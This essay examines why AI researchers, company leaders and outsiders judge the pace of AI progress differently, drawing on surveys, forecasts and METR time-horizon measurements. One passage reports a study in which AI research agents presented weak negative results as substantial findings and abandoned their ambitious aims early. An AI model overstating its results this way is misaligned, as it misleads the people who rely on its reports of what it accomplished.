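In 2023 the programmer Steve Newman tried to reconcile the obvious speed of AI progress with his view that AGI was decades away. He argued in *The AI Progress Paradox* that people can't see the full size of some problems until they have solved part of them.

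Newman's main example is self-driving cars. Engineers can't learn about the problem of windblown trash until a car can stay in its lane, and the car won't cover enough miles to encounter many fire crews until it can deal with trash. By 2023, Waymo and Cruise cars had driven millions of miles without a driver, and the companies were still discovering new difficulties. People had found that they could disable the cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods, and one Cruise car had driven into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete. Newman describes cancer research similarly. Drugs that worked for one patient failed for another, and researchers realized that cancer was many diseases.

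Suppose a team believes its problem has 100 parts and has solved 40 of them. Over the next year it solves 20 more but discovers 50 it hadn't known about. It has now solved 60 of 150 parts, which is still 40%, and the number of unsolved parts has grown from 60 to 90. An outsider who hears about the solutions thinks the team has had an excellent year. The team agrees, but it also knows it has further to go than it thought a year ago.

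This can look like the AI effect, and Newman treats the two as closely related. He thinks people could learn that chess was a poor test of general intelligence only by building programs that played it well.

An honest revision changes only the estimate of the work needed to reach a goal, while moving the standard changes the goal itself. Engineers had the same goal in 2007 and 2023, a car that could cope with ordinary roads, and a car stuck in wet concrete would have disappointed them in either year. Someone moving the standard might say that a machine would reason like a lawyer if it passed the bar exam, then demand that it also win a case in court after it passes.

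Changing the goal can be reasonable if the person explains what they have learned. Newman does this for the advanced biology exam that GPT-4 passed. He argues that it passed by using shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge, which is a testable claim about how the system works. Someone who changes the goal honestly should also lower some estimates, as Newman does. He points out that chess and the biology exam turned out not to need general intelligence, and that AI could succeed at other tasks unexpectedly soon for the same reason.

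His argument gets weaker each time someone uses it. A forecaster who has repeatedly seen the remaining work grow should allow for more growth in the next forecast. Newly discovered obstacles are then a reason to push the date back only if they exceed that allowance.

AI has also passed some of the limits that Newman named. In 2023 he wrote that self-driving cars were "still not ready for prime time", but *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes them as safer than human drivers. He also observed that language models had mastered only tasks that a qualified person could do in a few minutes, without background knowledge and without going back to revise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which Newman co-authored, agents worked on research projects for up to six days and did all the engineering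 without human help. These results don't settle whether simply enlarging the models of 2023 would lead to AGI, which is what Newman doubted, but they do show that AI took only three years to manage a task well outside the range he described.

### What AI researchers told the AAAI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a report in March 2025 on the future of AI research. Twenty-four experienced researchers wrote it, with contributors to some chapters, and surveyed the wider AAAI community. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025).

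Only 36% of survey respondents, or about 171 people, chose to answer the questions on perception. Of these, 47% disagreed and 32% strongly disagreed with the statement "The current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality of AI research and development." Together they make up 79% of those who answered, which is about 135 people, or 28% of all survey respondents.

The statement does not specify whose perception is meant or in which direction it errs. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported the result as a verdict on "public perceptions", but the word "public" isn't in the statement. Someone who thinks AI is much better than most people realize would also have had to disagree with it. Henry Kautz, a panel member who chaired the chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that most of the public and most scientists, including AI researchers,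 underestimate the best AI systems. He thought perception was a year or two behind the technology.

Most respondents probably did mean that people think too highly of AI. Asked how the mismatch was hindering research, 74% chose the answer that hype was driving the direction of research, and 78% supported a community effort to counter hype by checking claims about AI. According to the chapter's summary, a strong majority found current perceptions "overblown". Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who chaired the chapter, told Gizmodo that people accept the hype as accurate in much public discussion.

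However, these questions presupposed a mismatch or hype, so they measured annoyance with hype better than they measured whether respondents thought AI was overrated or underrated. People annoyed by hype were probably also more likely to choose this set of questions, and the chapter includes a warning about that kind of self-selection.

The same report gives an example of insiders underestimating AI. In the chapter on ethics and safety, the panel writes that even five years earlier, most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading system's behavior by telling it in plain English to respond as a wise and peaceful person would. By 2025 developers were doing it. The panel adds that such methods are still brittle, which a researcher would know but a casual user might not.

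### The winter of the 1980s

AI researchers argued publicly about inflated expectations four decades earlier. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript of a panel at the AAAI's 1984 conference. Drew McDermott of Yale opened the panel by describing a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. He then described a worst case for the next five years, in which the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative would fail, Japan would abandon its Fifth Generation computer project, every startup would close, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", though he didn't think it was likely.

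Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried, chiefly about large companies. Many had set up AI groups whose members had learned little more than an AI book could teach them. He predicted that when those groups disappointed, the companies' presidents would complain to senior defense officials, and research would suffer. Ron Ohlander, speaking for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was more hopeful. DARPA had sharply cut its work on speech understanding in the 1970s, but he put the chances of a similar cut at "nil".

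Schank judged the danger better. Much of the worst case that Drew McDermott had described but considered unlikely came true within the five years he gave. The market for Lisp machines, computers designed for the main programming language of AI, collapsed in 1987, and the Strategic Computing Initiative canceled new spending on AI in 1988, according to the article *AI winter*. The article also credits Marvin Minsky with a warning at the meeting, but he wasn't one of the panel's speakers.

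The episode supports the view that experienced researchers can see limits that investors and officials miss. But the panelists disagreed about whether outsiders expected too much. John McDermott, who built AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, had met people who believed that computers could do almost anything. When he asked how a program might help in their own work, they became cautious, and he often proposed something more ambitious than they did. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, had just spent several days discussing AI with members of the public and had to keep raising their expectations of what a teaching machine could do. An audience member objected that some companies did expect a great deal from staff who had read a book and attended a tutorial.

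If John McDermott and Waldrop were right, the same person can overrate AI in general and underrate what it could do for them. Outsiders might then report faster progress than researchers do when surveyed about "AI", but slower progress when surveyed about a particular job.

Researchers had also helped create the high expectations. Drew McDermott asked the panel how much of the mismatch was researchers' own fault. Schank recalled that ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had warned him that he was promising too much, and he had replied that he could do it all in ten years. He had not done it, and he now thought he might not manage it in fifty.

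The funding collapses gave researchers a reason to sound cautious whatever they believed. One businessman told the 1984 panel that his company was already dropping the terms "AI" and "expert systems" to control expectations. According to the AAAI report of 2025, the longer-term effect was that other computer scientists often viewed AI with skepticism, and before the recent success of neural networks, many people working on machine learning avoided calling it artificial intelligence. The field "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future", and left that speculation to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom. The AI researcher Toby Walsh has advised dampening public expectations.

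If a researcher in such a field promises too much, colleagues may blame them for the next winter, but colleagues are unlikely to remember a forecast that was too slow. So a researcher who says in public that progress is slow might have said so even if progress were fast. Company leaders have the opposite incentive, to overstate progress, because they need investors.

Caution can also outlast the conditions that justified it. In December 2019, the blog post *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* suggested that remarks from 1984 still described the feelings of many AI researchers. No AI winter followed. ChatGPT came out less than three years later, and investment in AI grew enormously.

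### Karpathy's case against agents

Karpathy was using AI agents every day when he criticized them in October 2025. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called early coding agents such as Claude and Codex extremely impressive. He was objecting to predictions that 2025 would be "the year of agents", a phrase that Zvi traces to Greg Brockman of OpenAI, among others. Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy accused the industry of attempting too big a jump and pretending that the results were amazing when they were "slop".

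He said nobody would yet hire an agent in place of an intern because agents weren't intelligent enough and couldn't operate a computer as a person does. They also lacked continual learning, so you couldn't tell them something once and expect them to remember it.

Karpathy said researchers had tried several times to build the complete agent too soon, and he knew from his own failures how easily this happens. At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It tried actions more or less at random and succeeded too rarely to learn from its successes. He now thinks the project came far too early, because such an agent needs to be built on a language model. An outsider who saw only the demonstrations would not have known what was missing.

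Karpathy gave much weaker reasons for expecting the remaining work to take a decade. Patel asked why it would take ten years rather than one or fifty, saying that even from afar he could see what agents lacked but had no idea how long fixing it would take. Karpathy answered that he had spent about 15 years watching predictions succeed and fail. The problems seemed solvable but difficult, and when he averaged it all out, "it just feels like a decade". Knowing exactly what is wrong with a system clearly requires an insider, but predicting when someone will fix it may not.

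Within months of the interview, Karpathy had almost stopped typing code himself. In 2026 he released Autoresearch, which Kirgis and colleagues list among recent experiments in automating AI research. An agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small language model, and an automatic measurement shows whether each change helped. Such an agent is still far from being an intern who remembers instructions and can be trusted with any task. But agents took over most of his typing far sooner than his October remarks might have led a listener to expect.

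### Checkable and open-ended work

When an AI agent writes code or tries to improve a training score, a computer can check the result, so the agent can try hundreds of variations and keep whatever works. It can't do that when it has to choose a worthwhile question or notice that a whole approach has failed, because no program can score those decisions. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

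A gap like that could lead outsiders to overrate progress, because the scores and records that reach the news come from checkable tasks. An expert needs days to judge a piece of open-ended work.

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents directly on open-ended research. They gave agents running on Anthropic's model Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

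The agents understood the questions and proposed directions similar to the authors' own. They then tested their ideas on small datasets, some of them artificial, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money for the model unspent. The AI reviewers they consulted never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats. When the team repeated one of the projects with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures recurred.

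A newspaper could truthfully have reported that agents had done all the engineering for two AI research projects in under a week. Many readers would have concluded that AI could now do AI research, which is the mistake researchers complain about.

Two papers are a small sample, though, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same question and may have preferred their own approach. The standard was high and somewhat arbitrary. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and the results suggest that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the papers accepted in the first. Bad luck probably doesn't explain scores as low as 1 and 2 out of 6, but many human researchers would also fail to meet that standard in six days.

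The study also can't show that the gap is growing, because it measured open-ended research at only one point in time. Even if it is growing, agents may be improving at both kinds of work, but faster where a computer can check the answer. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

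## The view that those closest to the newest systems see the fastest progress

Both explanations so far assume that researchers find AI progress slower than outsiders do, but by 2025 some company researchers were describing the opposite. One was Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, who had worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind. In a podcast interview that October, quoted in Global Advisors' *Quote*, he called talk of an AI bubble "very divorced" from what people inside the leading companies were seeing, and said they saw no slowdown at all.

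People close to the newest systems have an advantage over everyone else because they get to use models early and use them for work hard enough to show the improvement.

### Using models before release

OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, 2024, and released it in April 2025. For about four months most outsiders could read o3's test scores but couldn't try it, while OpenAI's own researchers could use it every day.

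A head start like this affects a researcher's opinion of how capable AI is today more than their opinion of how fast it is improving. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025 METR estimated that time horizons on software tasks had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a researcher who is four months ahead of the public has systems that can complete tasks 2^(4/7) ≈ 1.5 times as long. When public systems can complete two-hour tasks, the researcher's can complete three-hour tasks, and seven months later the figures are four and six hours. Both the researcher and the public have seen the time horizon double in seven months, so they should agree about the pace.

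The researcher and the outsider will disagree if the trend changes, because the researcher finds out four months earlier, or if the outsider stops keeping up. Someone who tried a free chatbot in 2023 and never went back has seen no progress since, and falls further behind every month. Early access therefore explains a brief difference between company researchers and attentive customers, but the large and lasting differences probably arise because some outsiders use old systems or none.

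### Progress that ordinary users don't notice

Even people who always use the latest model may see little change. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (Lovely, 2025) made this case in TIME after many articles had declared that AI had hit a wall. In June 2023 the best model scored barely above chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions, and by September 2024 one had outscored human experts. On a test of whether AI agents could fix real problems in open-source software, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Few people do graduate-level science or repair large programs, so few would have noticed these gains, and they still saw chatbots fail to count the letters in "strawberry".

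METR's method makes it possible to estimate how large this effect could be. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task. If t is the task's length and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that an agent's 80% time horizon is one fifth of its 50% time horizon, which makes β about 0.86. Now let h rise from 2 hours to 16 hours, an enormous improvement. On five-minute tasks, the success rate goes from 94% to 99%. On eight-hour tasks, it goes from 23% to 64%. A person with five-minute requests would need dozens of them to notice any difference, while an engineer who hands over a day's work would notice within a week.

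People who follow many tests also learn how scores usually rise. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours who writes about AI forecasts, admits he was slow to learn this. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) explains that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it gains two points in the first half-year and 16 in the fourth. A casual reader will think there was no progress for a year and then a sudden jump.

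Outsiders have to rely on other people's accounts of progress they can't see. Lovely wrote that there was some evidence of AI already speeding up scientific research. TIME later removed the essay's reference to a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which it said MIT had retracted. The essay's test scores don't depend on that paper, but they measure only how models performed on tests. The evidence that models were changing how scientists work was weaker.

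### Schrittwieser's argument about trends

In September 2025 Schrittwieser published a blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, that compared commentary on AI with the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. He wrote that politicians and journalists had kept treating a global outbreak as a remote possibility after case numbers made it predictable. He thought people were making similar mistakes about AI. Some saw it make programming errors and concluded that it would never program as well as a person. Others chatted with two successive models, noticed little difference and concluded that progress had stopped.

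An error shows how good a system is now, but you need at least two measurements to know whether it is improving. A chat is a poor measurement because, as noted above, it mostly consists of tasks that the older model could already do. The argument so far seems sound, but it doesn't show that the trend will continue. His own comparison to an epidemic suggests it may not, since no epidemic grows exponentially forever.

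Schrittwieser relied on two measures. One was METR's time horizon, which for GPT-5 was about 2 hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate. The other was GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares AI with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. Experts judge the results without knowing which is which, and the best model had tied with or beaten the professional in just under half of the comparisons. He made three dated predictions:

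- By the middle of 2026, models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day.
- Before the end of 2026, at least one model would match human experts across many industries.
- By the end of 2027, models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks.

The first implied slightly faster progress than METR's original trend. Going from 2 hours and 17 minutes to 8 hours takes 1.8 doublings. At seven months each, that is nearly 13 months, so the trend would have reached 8 hours in September 2026.

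Progress was faster than predicted. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The warning suggests that Mythos's 50% time horizon was close to or above 16 hours. METR (2026) says the uncertainty from its choice of tasks is often a factor of two in both directions, so a measurement of 16 hours would be compatible with anything from 8 to 32. Even 8 hours would meet the prediction weeks early.

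But a system that fails half the time can't be left to work unsupervised for a day. At an 80% success rate, Mythos managed tasks of only 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR also warns against reading an eight-hour time horizon as a day's work. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than an experienced employee would. Schrittwieser was right about the measured trend, but "work for a full day" overstates what METR measured.

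Whether the second prediction came true also depends on the test. In December 2025, a year before the deadline, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had tied with or beaten professionals in about 71% of GDPval comparisons. In GDPval, the model receives the material it needs and must produce a finished piece of work. On the complete freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, the best agent had reached only 15.8% by July 2026. A model can therefore match experts on well-defined assignments in many industries and still be unable to replace the freelancers who work in them. The deadline for the third prediction is still a year away.

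There were also serious reasons to expect the trend to slow. In January 2026, when many people in the AI industry had become more pessimistic, Rob Wiblin set them out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026). Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, had brought large gains since late 2024. But Wiblin reported that more than two thirds of the improvement seemed to come from giving the models more time to think, and the world didn't have enough chips to multiply that time again. He wasn't confident in the argument, because companies had always found something else to scale up when one method stopped producing gains. His doubt proved justified when Mythos arrived a few months later and the longest measured 80% time horizon rose from 1.5 hours to just over three.

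### Company leaders and other experts

Leaders of AI companies have the earliest access to new systems and predict the earliest dates for human-level or superhuman AI. Their forecasts, collected in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), range from 2026 to 2029. The paper compares them with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts in academia, industry and policy.

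In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked that panel about AGI. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Because the forecast is conditional, the median answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of the 80% chance that the condition holds. AGI becomes more likely than not when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The median expert put that probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it would reach 62.5% in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it makes the contrast with company leaders larger than the headline year suggests.

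Definitions make it smaller again, because the panel's AGI is a demanding one.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI, with no definition given | Probably by January 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | A system with all human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
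| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028, with a 65% chance |
| Median expert on the panel | April–May 2026 | A system on sale that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | 2050, if before 2100 |

For the panel, a single desk job that machines couldn't do well would delay AGI, as would high costs. The panelists also had to predict when more than half of them would agree that AGI existed, and reaching that agreement could take longer than building AGI.

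However, some leaders have used a definition about as demanding as the panel's. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected systems by 2027 with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes its description, which adds that these systems would use every interface available to a person doing digital work and reason on their own through tasks lasting days or even weeks. That forecast is more than twenty years earlier than the panel's, a gap that differing definitions can hardly explain. Leaders and panelists also differ on jobs. When someone wrote in August 2025 that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Elon Musk replied that the estimate was about right, whereas the median panelist expected white-collar employment to grow by 2%. Murphy and colleagues caution that the leaders' remarks and the panel's questions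 don't match exactly, but they find the overall difference clear.

### Hassabis and Legg

Hassabis's AGI timeline has drawn attention because it seems to be getting shorter. In April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he was saying three to five years by June and two to three by October. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told The Wall Street Journal.

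Wiblin reports that Hassabis said in early 2025 that AGI was three to five years away (2028 to 2030). In August 2025 he said five to ten years (2030 to 2035), possibly the lower end. His October 2026 forecast of 2028 or 2029 is close to his first. The industry's mood shifted in a similar way. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, adds that news outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures.

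He also proposes a strict test that few people would pass. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, defines minimal AGI more modestly, as a system that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The two men work at the same company with the same models, so much of the difference between their dates may come from their definitions.

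Legg's forecast is also hard to attribute to early access. In 2011, when DeepMind was a year old and no system like today's existed, he already gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. The newest models may have strengthened his view since then.

### Company staff compared with other experts

If using the newest systems made people expect faster progress, the staff of AI companies should expect it too, not just their chief executives. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists with one another on every question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold.

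This counts against the idea that being close to the newest systems explains fast forecasts, but it isn't decisive. Only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, so most of the 76 may have had no more access to new systems than any other customer. The groups were also small enough that the study could have missed moderate differences between them.

A later survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), recruited its industry group from the organizations that build the leading models. It found that forecasts differed much less between groups than within them. The median respondent in each group, from AI company employees to the general public, expected the US economy to grow 2.5% a year. Growth depends on many things besides AI's capabilities, and experts disagreed more about the economic effects of very capable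 AI than about how soon it would come. Even so, a typical employee doesn't seem to share the expectations of the people who run these companies, at least about the economy.

The two remaining possible explanations are that leaders say more than they believe, or that people with unusually high expectations of AI are the ones who start AI companies. Legg's 2011 forecast fits the second.

### People with less to gain

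The obvious objection to the leaders' forecasts is that leaders have to attract investors. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* credits them with the best view of the next generation of AI but also notes that their definitions are unclear. Hassabis based his October forecast partly on progress at Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that he also runs and that had raised $2.1 billion in May. Few people can know more about what its models do, but he also has a strong reason to speak well of them, so it is hard to separate his knowledge from his interest.

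Some of the leaders' predictions have been too bold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks three predictions for 2025 as missed: Amodei said AI would write 90% of code, Musk said it would be smarter than any human, and Altman said agents would join the workforce. The anonymous site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less accurate than average.

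One way to test the objection is to look for people who expect fast progress and have less to gain by saying so. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he believed this would cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.) He then co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. He seems unlikely to be talking up AI for money. Even so, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario described, a figure later raised to about 75%.

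People who leave AI companies don't always give up their financial interest in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AGI was imminent and founded an investment firm focused on AI, as AI Prophecy Index notes. He may have founded the firm because he believed his argument, but he now has a financial reason to want others to believe it.

Academics who changed their minds are better witnesses in this respect. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, told the US Senate in July 2023 that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could come within two decades, or even a few years. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, changed his mind in a similar way that year and left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Neither needed early access to be persuaded, since the systems that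 impressed them were largely public. But eminent researchers can also misjudge the pace of progress. In 2016 Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, a forecast that AI Forecast Ledger counts as missed.

A senior employee of an AI company privately told Wiblin that 2025 had led him to expect AGI later than he had before. He had hoped that training models on checkable work such as mathematics and programming would also make them better at messier tasks such as organizing an event, but it mostly didn't. Because he was close to the work, he saw a shortfall that an outsider reading about record test scores could easily have missed.

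These cases show that a person can sincerely expect fast progress without being paid to, and that someone inside a company can become more pessimistic. They can't show which opinion is more common among insiders, or which is right. People who change their minds dramatically are more likely to be interviewed than, for example, a professor who expected AGI in 2050 and still does.

### How both accounts can be true

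A company programmer and an academic who works on household robots are both insiders. In 2026, the programmer may give an agent a task that would have taken days of typing a year earlier, and watch it succeed. The academic may spend the same year teaching a robot to fold towels of an unfamiliar size. Both will be describing their own work accurately when the programmer calls progress astonishing and the academic calls it slow.

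Insiders who work together can also disagree, depending on what they look at. Wiblin quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models have become impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, but useful only as fast as the skeptics predicted. A researcher who tests new models therefore sees faster progress than a colleague who has to make them work for a hospital or an airline.

Following AI closely may also matter more than working in the field. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies by importance. Superforecasters raised their average answer by 0.39 points, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07. Superforecasters had more room to rise because they started lower than the experts. But most of them have no access to unreleased models, and they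 revised their answers by following public information.

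## What researchers say about progress in their own subfields

Two surveys have asked AI researchers to judge progress in their own subfields, which they know from years of work, whereas they know other subfields mostly at second hand. These surveys are the most direct evidence on whether people who have long worked in a field think it is progressing slowly.

### Hanson's survey

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, who had done AI research at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, spoke at a conference on uncertainty in AI, the branch that uses probability. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he wrote that the most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that described short videos in one sentence each. Human judges rated 26.7% of the sentences as true and 7.9% as describing something salient in the video. Hanson thought this was a good result for such a hard problem.

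He then asked how much of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability probability-related AI had covered in 20 years. His own guess was 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. He thought progress might even have slowed over 30 years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance. A few other people at the conference with 20 years in the field roughly agreed.

Over the next five years Hanson put the question to about 15 experts he met at workshops and talks. The last column of the table is a linear extrapolation of how many more years each field would need at its average past rate.

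| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Further years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
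| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years | 380 |
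| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Some answers don't fit in the table. Margaret Boden, who had written about AI since the 1970s, answered 5% without naming a subfield. Peter Norvig of Google said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in 20 years, but that answering deeper questions still had a long way to go. Boi Faltings worked on constraint satisfaction, in which programs look for a solution that meets a list of conditions, such as a timetable without clashes. He said the field had been past human level for 20 years, and Kautz agreed.

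Rossi's estimate of 10% was for nearly the same field as Faltings's. Their estimates may differ because they had different tasks in mind. A computer can find a timetable that satisfies 500 written conditions much faster than any person, but somebody first has to find out what the school cares about and write the conditions down. Cardie and Kautz, who both answered for language, gave 20% and 10%, so even experts on the same subject can differ by a factor of two.

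The dates of the answers are also informative. Nobody who answered in 2012 had noticed any acceleration. Four people noticed it from 2014 onward, and the three who said when it began put the start between about 2011 and 2013, when neural networks were starting to win contests in recognizing images. According to the summary at the top of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, only one respondent observed acceleration, but the table below it lists the same four. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI.)

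Hanson asked people to judge their field as researchers had conceived of it 20 years earlier. Without that rule, people could define their field as only the areas that had done well. But the rule also leaves out abilities that nobody had thought of as a goal in 1992.

### From a percentage to a date

Hanson inferred from these answers that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and maybe a great many centuries. If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in T years, the time it still needs at the same average rate is

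T × (1 − f) / f

At a constant rate, a subfield that covered 5% of the distance to human level in 20 years would need another 20 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 380 years to cover the rest. At 10%, it would need 180. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) gives a median of 372 years from 2020 for Hanson's respondents. Mitchell's answer gives the same number, because 8 of her 380 years had passed by 2020. Using the median amounts to assuming that human-level AI will arrive when half of the subfields have reached human level.

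When the fraction is small, a slight change in it greatly changes the forecast. Answering 4% instead of 5% adds a hundred years, while answering 19% instead of 20% adds about five. Probably no one can tell whether analogical reasoning has come 4% or 5% of the way, so the difference between 380 and 480 years isn't based on anything the respondents know.

The assumption of a constant rate matters even more. Suppose a field's yearly gains double every five years, and it makes 1 unit of progress in the first five years, then 2, then 4, then 8, for a total of 15 units in 20 years. If those 15 units are 5% of the distance to human level, the full distance is 300. Over the next 20 years the field gains 16, 32, 64 and 128 units, which brings it to 255. It would gain another 256 in the following five years but needs only 45, which takes a little more than a year. The field therefore reaches human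 level about 21 years after the 5% mark.

A researcher who says "5% in 20 years" can be right about past progress whether human-level machines are 380 years away, as they would be at a constant rate, or 21, as they would be if progress doubled every five years. The five-year doubling is only an example, and no respondent reported one. But it shows that a researcher's report of slow progress is different from a forecast someone else makes from it.

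### The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers

AI Impacts put a similar question to researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. It asked which area they had worked in for longest and for how long. It then asked what fraction of the distance the area had covered so far between where it was when they started and where it would have to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks studied in it.

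Hanson's question covered 20 years, while this one covered each person's own time in the area, which might be three years or thirty. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 responses. It left out people who said their subfield had already covered the whole distance, which makes the fields look slightly further behind.

Sixty-seven percent of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field than in the first. Extrapolating each person's average rate gave a median of 36 years from 2020, or 2056. The survey's median respondent also gave 2056 as the year for a 50% chance of HLMI, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

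The machine learning researchers' answers implied 36 years to human level, about a tenth of the 372 years from Hanson's survey. Hanson suggested that the gap arose because he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field, while most of the machine learning researchers had far less. When AI Impacts divided the answers by experience, the implied time rose steeply with experience.

| Time in the subfield | Respondents | Median years from 2020 to human level |
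|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 years or more (included in the row above) | 8 | 142 |

The veterans' figure comes from eight people, so one or two different answers could have moved it by decades. The 86-year figure is more reliable because it comes from 38 people, and it is still more than three times the newcomers' 24 years.

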